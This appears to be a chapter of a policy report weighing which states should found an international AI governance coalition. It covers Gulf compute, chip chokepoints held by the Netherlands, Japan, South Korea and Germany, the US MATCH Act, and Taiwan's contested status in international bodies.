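Hosting large data centres gives the Emirates a better claim to membership than wealth does, at least in a coalition that wants to prevent dangerous training runs. Such a coalition needs inspectors in every data centre large enough for a dangerous run, and the host government controls who enters. If the Emirates stayed outside, a developer under pressure at home might move its training to Abu Dhabi. An American developer would still have to obey the US government there, but G42 or an Emirati ministry could use chips already in the country even if the United States stopped all further sales.

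This is a good reason to want the Emirates to sign an agreement, but they could sign after others had drafted it. Malaysia, Brazil or any other country that built a large enough site could make the same claim.

The argument from energy depends on the Gulf adding compute that would not otherwise exist. Europe 2031 casts doubt on this for Europe, because the supply chain already makes chips at close to its maximum rate, so a new data centre there mostly takes chips that would have gone elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the Gulf as long as chips are scarcer than electricity. If power became the tighter limit, as it may in some American states, countries that could supply several gigawatts quickly would have more leverage. They would still not hold a chokepoint, because developers could look for power in Canada, Norway or India.

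Capital would matter most in a joint project to build AGI. Forethought's plan sets shares aside for later investors, so a Gulf fund could invest without its government being a founder. Gulf governments could fairly object that early investors take the most risk and usually get the best terms. If the founders could not raise enough among themselves, they would probably have to offer seats in exchange for funding.

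The main objection to giving the Gulf states a founding seat is that the United States can cut off their chip supply. Almost every country depends on American chip designs, so dependence alone cannot disqualify a state. But US rules already provide the means to cut off the Gulf states, with a date attached for the two largest Emirati buyers. A founder in that position would find it hard to vote against Washington.

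The likelihood of a cut-off is disputed. The executive branch decides on licences, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, which should outlast the change of leadership at Nvidia. But members of Congress were pressing in November 2026 to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. The July rule cites the Emirates' help against Iran and values their investments in the United States at over $1 trillion. These are reasons for Washington to keep supplying the Emirates, but they do not assure other members of a coalition that the Emirates would act independently.

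Critics also fear that computing power in Abu Dhabi could end up being rented to Beijing, as Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate, and the company maintains that the new rule will strengthen security, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. If the critics are right, a coalition has more reason to bind the Emirates to its rules on who may rent compute. Their concern counts against sharing the secrets of a joint project with the Emirates, but not against admitting them to a chip agreement.

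War is a more practical risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail global compute growth but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Unlike a rule based on announced capacity, a rule based on operating chips would adjust to such delays.

On present evidence, no Gulf state would pass a compute test of 5 percent, so the case for including one has to rest on politics or future capacity. The Emirates and Qatar have both signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Governments outside that group might object to an Emirati founding seat as a second vote for Washington, much as the American delegate at the ILO objected to more seats for the British Empire. The objection would be harder to answer if American companies owned most of the chips behind the Emirati claim, and G42 may be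 one of those companies after April 2027.

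## States that control chip chokepoints: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would all fail a strict developer test, and probably none holds 5 percent of the world's AI chips. Their claim to a founding seat is that the most advanced chip factories depend on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals, and that most of the memory in AI processors is South Korean.

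### What counts as control

A state controls a chokepoint if three conditions hold. First, few companies in the world make a product, and those under the state's authority make most of it. Second, buyers would need years to find or build a replacement. Third, the government has the legal power to stop sales and enough political freedom to use that power.

On the first condition, Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, lists "dual-use" goods, which have uses in both civilian industry and weapons programmes. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A coalition that wanted to restrict chips would therefore have fewer companies to watch and fewer governments to persuade.

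The number of companies can be misleading, though. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, but an embargo would still need two governments to cooperate. The number also doesn't show how long a replacement would take to develop. A company may be the only supplier of a simple part because the market is too small for two, and a rival might copy the part within months.

The third condition draws on *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, which gives power to the governments with authority over those hubs. Such a government can collect information about what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut an opponent off from it (the chokepoint effect). Both require laws and agencies that let the state give orders to the company that runs the hub.

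One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. In 2018 the United States wanted it to do so again. The European Union opposed the new American sanctions and had forbidden European companies to obey them, but SWIFT suspended the banks anyway. American pressure counted for more than European law, and the same could happen with a Dutch company.

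The panopticon effect also matters for chips. ASML knows who has bought every EUV machine, and its engineers maintain them. A coalition that wanted to estimate how many advanced chips the world could make would have good reason to ask ASML for that information.

### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML

The Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the government let the licence expire. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

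The argument then moved to immersion machines, the most capable deep-ultraviolet (DUV) equipment. These put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer circuits than dry machines can. The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022 and pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. From September 2023 the Netherlands required licences to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

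A month later the United States extended its own rules to two older ASML models when the buyer was an advanced Chinese factory. It could do this because the machines contained some American technology. The Netherlands regained authority over these exports in September 2024, but only by introducing a licence requirement much like the American one for the same two models. ASML then began applying to The Hague for permission instead of to Washington.

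### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced a bill that would leave the Netherlands less room for its own policy. The House version is U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate version differs mainly in tone, with more emphasis on incentives for allies, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

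A clause in the House bill headed "Identifying Chokepoints" would give American officials 60 days from enactment to list the chipmaking equipment that China, Russia and other "countries of concern" cannot yet replace. A machine or component would qualify if American rules could cover it and if no country of concern made, in high volume, a product comparable to the global market leader's. Some equipment, including every immersion DUV machine, would be listed regardless of what the officials found.

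American diplomats would then ask allies that supply this equipment to ban its sale to countries of concern and to stop servicing machines at the most sensitive factories. After 150 days, officials would have to certify that all of these allies had complied or name those that had not. The United States would apply its own controls to exports from the allies named. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were already taking concrete steps. The law would expire after five years.

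The bill reaches foreign companies by covering any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little, or chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Few modern machines could work without such chips. Officials could instead restrict the supply of essential components to the foreign manufacturer.

The service rules might hurt Chinese factories sooner than a ban on new machines would. American equipment makers cannot service tools in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. According to ChinaTalk, both companies keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines and change parts. Some experts believe advanced tools would stop working within a year without this help.

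ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of these engineers are Chinese and could keep repairing the machines for another employer. Getting parts would be harder. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the usual replacements come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes.

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. By late June, ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts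 Europe at a disadvantage*).

The Netherlands has money at stake as well as sovereignty. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, but its share fell to about 16 percent in the first half of 2026.

Congress was considering the bill as part of its annual defence act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that in early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. He still expected enough support for further limits on technology exports to China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

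### The Hague's veto and Washington's

The Dutch and US governments can each stop ASML from selling a new EUV machine. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for any destination outside the European Union, including a factory in Arizona, and US law cannot compel it to grant one. As long as ASML depends on American technology, the United States can also block a sale, so the Netherlands cannot supply a country that the United States wants to exclude.

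ASML could not easily remove the American technology from its machines. Its EUV light sources come from Cymer's operations in California and took many years to develop. ASML depends less on American technology for its DUV machines, because Gigaphoton also makes lasers for them. If ASML tried to design out every American part, it would probably start with the DUV machines, which may be why the bill sets the limit for American content at zero.

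The United States would harm its own interests by enforcing its veto against ASML itself, so the threat works best if Washington never has to carry it out. ChinaTalk lists the available penalties as fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. Without that technology, ASML could not build machines for Intel or Micron either.

In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts the MATCH Act would end the same way. The United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over chip equipment for years, and both have tacitly accepted its rules as a way to stop smuggling through other countries. European leaders in 1982 also saw the pipeline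 as a matter of national security, whereas chip equipment sales to China mainly benefit particular companies.

The Dutch veto would matter most to a coalition that wants to restrict chips if the United States relaxed its own controls, as it did for H20 chips in 2025. If an American president wanted to allow EUV sales to China as part of a trade deal, ASML would still need a Dutch licence. Dutch membership would therefore protect the other members against an American reversal, though it would add little while the United States favoured strict controls.

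The Netherlands clearly meets the first two conditions for a chokepoint and has the legal power to meet the third, but its political freedom to do so is largely untested. It has used its licensing power mostly at American request, so nobody knows whether it would refuse to license a machine that Washington wanted delivered.

### Japan's many smaller holds

Japan supplies more steps of the chipmaking process than the Netherlands does, though no single Japanese company is as hard to replace as ASML. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before EUV exposure and develop them afterwards. Lasertec makes the only commercial machines that use EUV light to inspect finished masks for defects. A flaw in a mask would appear on every chip printed from it, so chipmakers cannot safely skip this check.

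Japanese firms also make around 90% of the world's photoresists, which are light-sensitive chemicals, by the usual industry estimates. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, produce about half of all silicon wafers. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, a leading photoresist maker, giving the government more direct influence over the company than export law alone provides.

Japan has shown that it will use such supplies against a friendly country. In July 2019 it tightened licensing for exports to South Korea of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and a plastic used in displays. The two governments were then in dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, although Japan gave national security as its reason. It lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

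South Korean chip production continued throughout the dispute. Local companies expanded their output of hydrogen fluoride fairly quickly. The most advanced photoresists were harder to replace, and some of the alternative supply reportedly came from a Japanese-controlled plant in Belgium. Japan also kept approving many sales, so the dispute doesn't show what a complete ban would do. It does show that one product can take much longer to replace than another, even when both come from the same country and have similar market shares.

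Japan's controls on chip equipment took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 kinds of machine. They require licences for most destinations, without naming China, and have simpler procedures for 42 countries and regions that Japan trusts. Like the Netherlands, Japan still lets its companies service advanced equipment in China, and the MATCH Act would give it the same 150 days to stop. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies that the bill could affect.

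The government is also trying to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan. It has heavily subsidised Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with backing from Toyota, Sony and other Japanese firms. Rapidus is working with the American company IBM on chips of the "2-nanometre" generation. It made its first prototype transistors in 2025 and aimed to begin mass production in 2027.

If the factory succeeds, Japan would have some ability to make advanced chips as well as to block others from making them, though the factory relies on ASML's machines and technology from IBM. Making a few prototypes is also much easier than making millions of chips with few defects. For now, Japan's claim to a founding seat rests on its chipmaking equipment and materials.

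### South Korea's share of memory

South Korean companies took about 83 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) gives the figures for earlier quarters.

| Share of HBM revenue | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
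| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Both South Korean firms | 79% | 79% | 83% |
| Micron (United States) | About 21% | 21% | 18% |

SK Hynix lost 14 points of market share in a year, but South Korea's total share rose because Samsung gained more. A test based only on the leading company would have suggested that South Korea's chokepoint was weakening. The rule for choosing founding members should therefore combine the shares of all companies under one government.

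Samsung's jump of 12 points in one quarter suggests that an established competitor can catch up faster than SK Hynix implied when it told investors that rivals could not copy its advantages "in a short period of time". Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4, the newest generation, in February 2026 and makes the chip at the base of each memory stack in its own foundry. A newcomer would lack Samsung's factories and its decades of experience with memory.

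The harder question is how much Micron could do if South Korean supplies stopped. With 18 percent of the market, it would have to expand output to

100 / 18 ≈ 5.6

times the present level to replace everything, if revenue is a fair guide to volume. New memory factories take several years to build and fill with equipment. South Korea could therefore cause a severe shortage, but it could not cut off the United States entirely.

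South Korea has less political room to act than its market share suggests. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has large memory plants in Wuxi and Dalian. China could put pressure on these factories if South Korea joined an embargo. The United States can also put pressure on them because they need American equipment. The two companies had standing permission to import this equipment until the end of 2025, when the United States replaced it with yearly approvals.

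The MATCH Act would exempt these plants from the ban on equipment sales to all of China. The exemption covers existing factories that still belong to companies from outside the countries of concern. Congress could narrow it later, so the companies would still have reason to worry about decisions in Washington.

In December 2024, the United States also restricted exports of HBM itself to China, including HBM that South Korean firms make at home with American technology. South Korea's position on sales to China is therefore similar to that of the Netherlands. It has little freedom to supply Chinese chip designers, though it could refuse to supply American ones at enormous cost to its own companies.

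South Korea is unusual because it nearly passes weaker forms of all three tests. It might meet a developer test with a twelve-month limit. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and companies. If each chip matched two and a half H100s, they would total 650,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 percent of the world total in July 2026. That share will be lower by the time all the chips arrive, since other countries are buying too.

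The Netherlands has a stronger claim than South Korea under the chokepoint test but almost none under the other two. A coalition that admitted only the best performers on each measure could choose the United States, China and the Netherlands and leave out South Korea, even though South Korea is one of the few countries that could contribute models, data centres and memory.

### Where the chain stops

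ASML buys some of its most important parts from Germany. Glass absorbs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV machine has to guide it with mirrors, and only Zeiss makes mirrors that are precise enough. A powerful laser from Trumpf, another German company, produces the light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma about 50,000 times a second.

If the Netherlands qualifies as the only country that can make EUV lithography machines, Germany seems to qualify too, because only it can make the mirrors they need. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project includes Germany for this reason, but Belfield's list of five states for a chip agreement leaves it out. The MATCH Act would probably treat Germany as an allied supplier, because the act defines equipment to include components.

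Zeiss and Trumpf have suppliers of their own, so the same argument could extend to countries whose companies refine metals or purify gases. A coalition needs a rule for how far up the supply chain to go, or its founding members could include every country that makes a specialised part.

Replacement time offers one. Let R be the number of years that others would need to replace a state's supply, and let S be the number of years that stocks, recycling and spare capacity could cover. The shortage would then last

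R − S

years. A state would qualify if the shortage held back production of most frontier chips for longer than a limit T. Three years is a reasonable first choice for T. Belfield expects advanced chips to become outdated within a few years, so a longer shortage would leave developers without a current generation of hardware.

Nobody has published comparable replacement times for the whole chain, so the entries below are rough judgements based on how many rival producers exist and how long a new plant takes to build.

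| Supply | Main source | R, in years | S, in years | Shortage above 3 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 10 or more | About 1 | Yes |
| EUV mirrors | Germany | 10 or more | Under 1 | Yes |
| HBM | South Korea | 3–5 | Under 1 | Possibly |
| Advanced photoresists | Japan | 2–4 | Under 1 | Possibly |
| Silicon wafers | Japan | 2–3 | Under 1 | No |
| Purified neon | Several countries | 1–2 | Under 1 | No |

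Lasers in DUV machines use neon, and before 2022 two Ukrainian companies supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers needed. Both stopped production when Russia invaded. Prices rose steeply, but chip factories kept running on stocks, recycled gas and new suppliers. A rule based on market share might have given Ukraine a founding seat, but one based on how long a supplier takes to replace would not.

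Japan shows why the rule should cover everything a country supplies instead of one product at a time. Buyers could perhaps replace Japanese wafers within three years if they lost nothing else. They would have far more trouble if they lost wafers, photoresists, coating machines and mask inspection all at once, because a new supplier of one product often needs another Japanese product to test its own. Japan would probably qualify under such a rule.

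The same reasoning could let in China as a refiner of minerals. China dominates the refining of gallium and rare earths. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them the next month. Chipmaking needs only small amounts of most of these materials, so stocks could last a long time and S would be large. But a ban on several minerals at once might still pass the three-year limit, and ChinaTalk mentions rare earths as a possible Chinese response to the MATCH Act. Including China on this basis would be only a small problem for the rule, since China also has a strong claim as the home of leading developers.

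Germany meets the criterion for replacement time but may not meet the one for legal control. European Union governments can restrict the movement of goods to other member states only in limited cases, such as a threat to public security. Germany would have to rely on such an exception to withhold mirrors from ASML, and the Dutch government or the companies could challenge it in court. The Netherlands has a clearer power over the finished machines, because they leave the EU and EU law allows national controls on such exports.

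Germany would therefore be a weaker candidate than the Netherlands, but its exclusion would depend on EU law. If Germany obtained a clear legal power over Zeiss's mirrors, it would meet all three conditions. The founders could also ask Germany to promise not to obstruct ASML's supply, which would deal with the risk without adding a founding seat.

If T were one year, South Korea would easily qualify, and several producers of ordinary materials might too. If it were ten years, perhaps only the Netherlands and Germany would qualify. Founders could manipulate the result by choosing T with particular countries in mind, as the ILO's officials did when they chose criteria to protect Italy and India. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on T before anyone estimates R for each country.

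### Whether chokepoints last

China is trying to make all of these products itself, so a state could keep a seat based on a chokepoint it no longer controls. China began mass production of immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. James compares the five with 130 for ASML in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

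The Chinese machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a factory needs equipment that stays accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early machines cannot demonstrate. Even so, the machines would give China a fallback if foreign companies stopped selling or repairing DUV equipment.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. By December 2025 it had built a prototype, but production was still years off. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source, as Li reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. All else being equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would take twenty times as long as one with a 300-watt source to give a wafer the same exposure.

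The start-up's light source was three to five years from mass production. A complete machine also needs mirrors, precise moving stages and a way to keep them all aligned, so this estimate is compatible with Low, Turner and Dean's forecast that commercial production will begin in the late 2030s. If the light source arrived on time and the other parts followed quickly, commercial production would begin earlier than they forecast.

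By Counterpoint's figures, the three established companies account for the whole HBM market after rounding, so any Chinese supplier has almost no share. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of the kind of memory that goes into HBM, had planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026, two generations behind the HBM4 that Samsung began to ship in February. CXMT is also among the expected buyers of the new Chinese DUV machines.

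Export controls may speed up this work. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. ASML has an interest in saying so, but South Korea's response to Japan's 2019 restrictions supports the claim. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese equipment for etching and depositing thin layers is already at or near the level that advanced chips require. Cutting off China's access to foreign versions of this equipment would probably hand the market to Chinese firms.

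These changes are a reason to review a supplier's seat regularly. They are a weaker reason to reject the chokepoint test itself, because the other tests measure things that change faster. A country's lag behind the best model can change within weeks, while the Netherlands has been the only source of EUV machines since ASML began selling them.

If China did succeed in making EUV machines, an embargo on them would need China's agreement as well as the Netherlands'. A coalition that planned to restrict chips for twenty years would have to prepare for that, perhaps by inviting any state that came within T years of making the machines itself.

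### Blocking power and fitness to govern

Some critics would object that the ability to stop chip production gives a government no special insight into AI. A Dutch export official who knows a lot about lithography may know very little about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. These critics would argue that if founding members write rules on training runs, they should understand how those runs work.

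The strength of this objection depends on what the coalition does. An agreement on chip sales would consist largely of licences, customs checks and records of where machines are, work the Dutch and Japanese governments have done for years. They would contribute less to a body that decided when a new model was safe to release, but that body could hire its own experts, just as the governments that host frontier developers would have to hire experts on chip equipment.

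Supplier states also have commercial interests that could distort their votes. The Netherlands would be voting on restrictions that cost ASML billions of dollars, and South Korea would want to protect its companies' factories in China. The United States would have a similar conflict when voting on rules for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Excluding every government with money at stake would leave the coalition with no members that have power over AI.

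A more serious difficulty is that a supplier state could use its veto over equipment to block rules on other matters. The Netherlands might threaten to withhold machines because it disliked a rule on model testing, just as a state with frontier developers might threaten to let them ignore an export rule. Founders could reduce this risk by giving supplier states a strong vote on exports and equipment and a weaker one on model standards. The Netherlands would probably accept a weaker vote on model testing more readily than an agreement that left decisions about ASML to Washington.

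## Taiwan's chip industry and its contested status in international bodies

Factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating in AI systems. Yet only about a dozen governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as a province. Admitting only states as founders could therefore exclude a supplier that almost every frontier developer depends on, but naming Taiwan as a founder could stop China from joining.

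### TSMC at home and abroad

The 90 percent figure comes from Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), and TSMC makes most of those chips. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market is lower because that market includes simpler chips for cars and household goods. The research firm TrendForce put that share at 71 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

Factories outside Taiwan make 10 percent of the world total, so they would have to increase their output tenfold if production in Taiwan stopped. By comparison, Micron would need less than a sixfold increase to replace South Korean memory. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began making chips there more than four years later, even though it already knew the process. Stocks would probably run out within a year. Taiwan would qualify under the three-year limit suggested for the chokepoint test.

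Taipei also has legal power over these chips. It licenses exports of strategic goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. Large investments abroad also require its approval, and officials have said that TSMC's foreign factories should stay two generations behind its best ones at home. But other governments can also block sales of these chips. TSMC stopped selling to Huawei in 2020 because of an American rule, and it cannot expand without Dutch machines.

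Some production is moving to the United States. In May 2026, the Stimson Center counted one working factory in Arizona out of six planned. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan's government has said it would be impossible to move 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States. That would be a larger shift than the American target, because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world.

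TSMC expects Arizona to hold about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once all the factories there are finished. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan. Packaging is moving to Arizona more slowly than wafer production, so wafers made there may still have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

Less advanced production has moved to Japan. TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto opened in February 2024 and began mass production that December. It makes older kinds of chip, mainly for cars and image sensors. In February 2026 the company told the Japanese government that it planned to make 3-nanometre chips at a second factory under construction there.

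Each foreign factory puts some of TSMC's output under another government's authority, so Taiwan's claim to a founding seat will weaken if the plans for these factories succeed. The claim is unlikely to disappear before the Arizona factories are finished.

### Three readings of Resolution 2758

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan and kept China's seat at the United Nations. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 2758, which gave the seat to the People's Republic. The resolution recognises Beijing's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the president in Taipei, from the UN and its related organisations. It does not mention Taiwan. The United States had proposed seating both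 governments, but the Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 first and never voted on the American plan.

Beijing maintains that the resolution settled the matter permanently. It holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the government representing China therefore represents Taiwan. In Beijing's view, Taiwan can take part in international bodies only by arrangement with Beijing.

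Taipei replies that the Assembly decided only who represents China. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, so Taipei denies that the resolution gave Beijing any right to represent the island's 23 million people.

The United States recognises Beijing as China's only legal government and "acknowledges" its claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. American officials have argued that Resolution 2758 took no position on Taiwan's final status and does not bar the island from taking part in the UN system. The United States supports Taiwan's membership of bodies that do not require statehood, and more limited participation in those that do.

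The UN Secretariat has taken a position closer to Beijing's. In 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon returned Taiwan's membership application, citing General Assembly Resolution 2758, and the United States objected to his explanation. In 2010 the UN's lawyers wrote that the organisation considers Taiwan a province of China with no separate status.

Governments can found an AI coalition outside the UN and admit whomever they like, but the wording of their treaty could exclude Taiwan by accident. Many treaties are open to "all States" and name the UN Secretary-General as depositary, the official who receives signatures. When an entity's statehood is in doubt, the Secretary-General follows the practice of the General Assembly, and so would turn Taiwan away. Founders who wanted to leave Taiwan's membership open would have to choose another depositary or write a different membership clause.

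### How Taiwan has taken part elsewhere

Taiwan, as the Republic of China, helped found the Asian Development Bank in 1966. When the People's Republic of China joined in 1986, the bank kept Taiwan as a member but renamed it "Taipei,China". Taiwan boycotted the next two annual meetings over the name, then returned under protest, and it still has its shares and votes.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) calls its members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined at the same time in 1991, after South Korea negotiated a memorandum between them and the existing members. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei", and by custom its president sends an envoy to the leaders' meeting.

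China tested this arrangement in 2026, when it hosted the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Taipei complained that its invitation had come by email instead of letter, and asked for a written guarantee of equal treatment. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). President Lai Ching-te sent Stan Shih, founder of the computer company Acer, and said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis" (AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026)).

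EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reports that Shih attended the APEC meeting on 18 and 19 November, which Xi Jinping chaired and which had artificial intelligence on its agenda. China thus received Taiwan's envoy for talks that included AI while it refused to speak to Taiwan's president and the Chinese military operated around the island every day, according to Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026).

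Taiwan's legal position is strongest in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Membership is open to any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade and the other matters the agreement covers. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, named for the islands it controls. China was not a member and had no formal say, but in 1992 the members agreed that Taiwan should not enter before China. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China. It has the same rights as any other member and has brought trade disputes in its own name.

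Taiwan has had a much weaker status, that of observer, at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization. From 2009 to 2016 the organisation's director-general invited "Chinese Taipei" to attend one year at a time. Beijing agreed because President Ma Ying-jeou's government accepted a formula under which both sides belonged to one China. Ma's successor, Tsai Ing-wen, did not accept it, and Taiwan has not been invited since 2016. The organisation's legal officer said in 2020 that a director-general may invite Taiwan only with clear support from the member states.

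The civil aviation organisation ICAO let Taiwan attend its assembly once, in 2013. The head of Taiwan's aviation authority came as a guest of the president of ICAO's Council, again with Beijing's approval. ICAO did not invite Taiwan in 2016, although Taiwan manages busy airspace and has to follow ICAO's rules.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has continued nuclear inspections in Taiwan even though Taiwan has no seat at the agency. Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. On 6 December 1971, six weeks after Resolution 2758, it signed an inspection agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Three days later the agency's Board recognised Beijing as the representative of China. The agency describes its relations with Taiwan as "non-governmental". China joined the IAEA in 1984 and has allowed the arrangement to continue.

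| Body | Taiwan's position | Legal device | Beijing's consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank | Founding member, 1966 | New name, "Taipei,China" | Not needed at the founding; the name was part of China's entry | Continues |
| APEC | Member since 1991 | Members are "economies" | Needed | Continues |
| WTO | Member since 2002 | Separate customs territory | Not legally needed, but China entered first | Continues |
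| World Health Assembly | Observer, 2009–2016 | Yearly invitation | Needed in practice | Lapsed |
| ICAO assembly | Guest, 2013 | Single invitation | Needed in practice | Lapsed |
| IAEA | Inspected without membership since 1971 | Agreement with the agency and the United States | Not needed at the start | Continues |

Taiwan needed Beijing's consent both to join APEC and to observe the World Health Assembly, but only its place in APEC survived the 2016 change of government in Taipei. APEC membership continues until someone ends it, while Taiwan needed a new invitation to observe each assembly. China could therefore let Taiwan's observer status lapse simply by withholding support.

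### Guest, endorser and participant in Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, aims partly to reduce dependence on China. Its organisers therefore did not have to worry about keeping China as a participant when they decided what to do about Taiwan.

The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants and guests it published on 11 December 2025, the day before the first Pax Silica summit. A fact sheet then listed Taiwan as a guest contributor, along with Canada, the European Union and the OECD. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He said Taiwan had attended the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025).

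Helberg said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei. That explanation is weak because the United States also has economic talks with Japan, South Korea and Britain, which were full participants. Helberg came closer to the likely reason when he answered a Taiwanese reporter's question about full participation by asking for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

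Those conversations led to a joint statement on 27 January 2026, when Helberg met Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, in Washington. In it the two sides endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration, but Taiwan did not sign the declaration itself. The Taipei Times reported that Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry. The statement also included a plan for further cooperation, which President Lai welcomed as a boost to economic security.

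By the second summit, on 25 June, nine more governments and bodies had signed, including the European Union, which had been a guest with Taiwan in December. Taiwan remained a "non-signatory participant" and sent Isabel Hou, a deputy minister of digital affairs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

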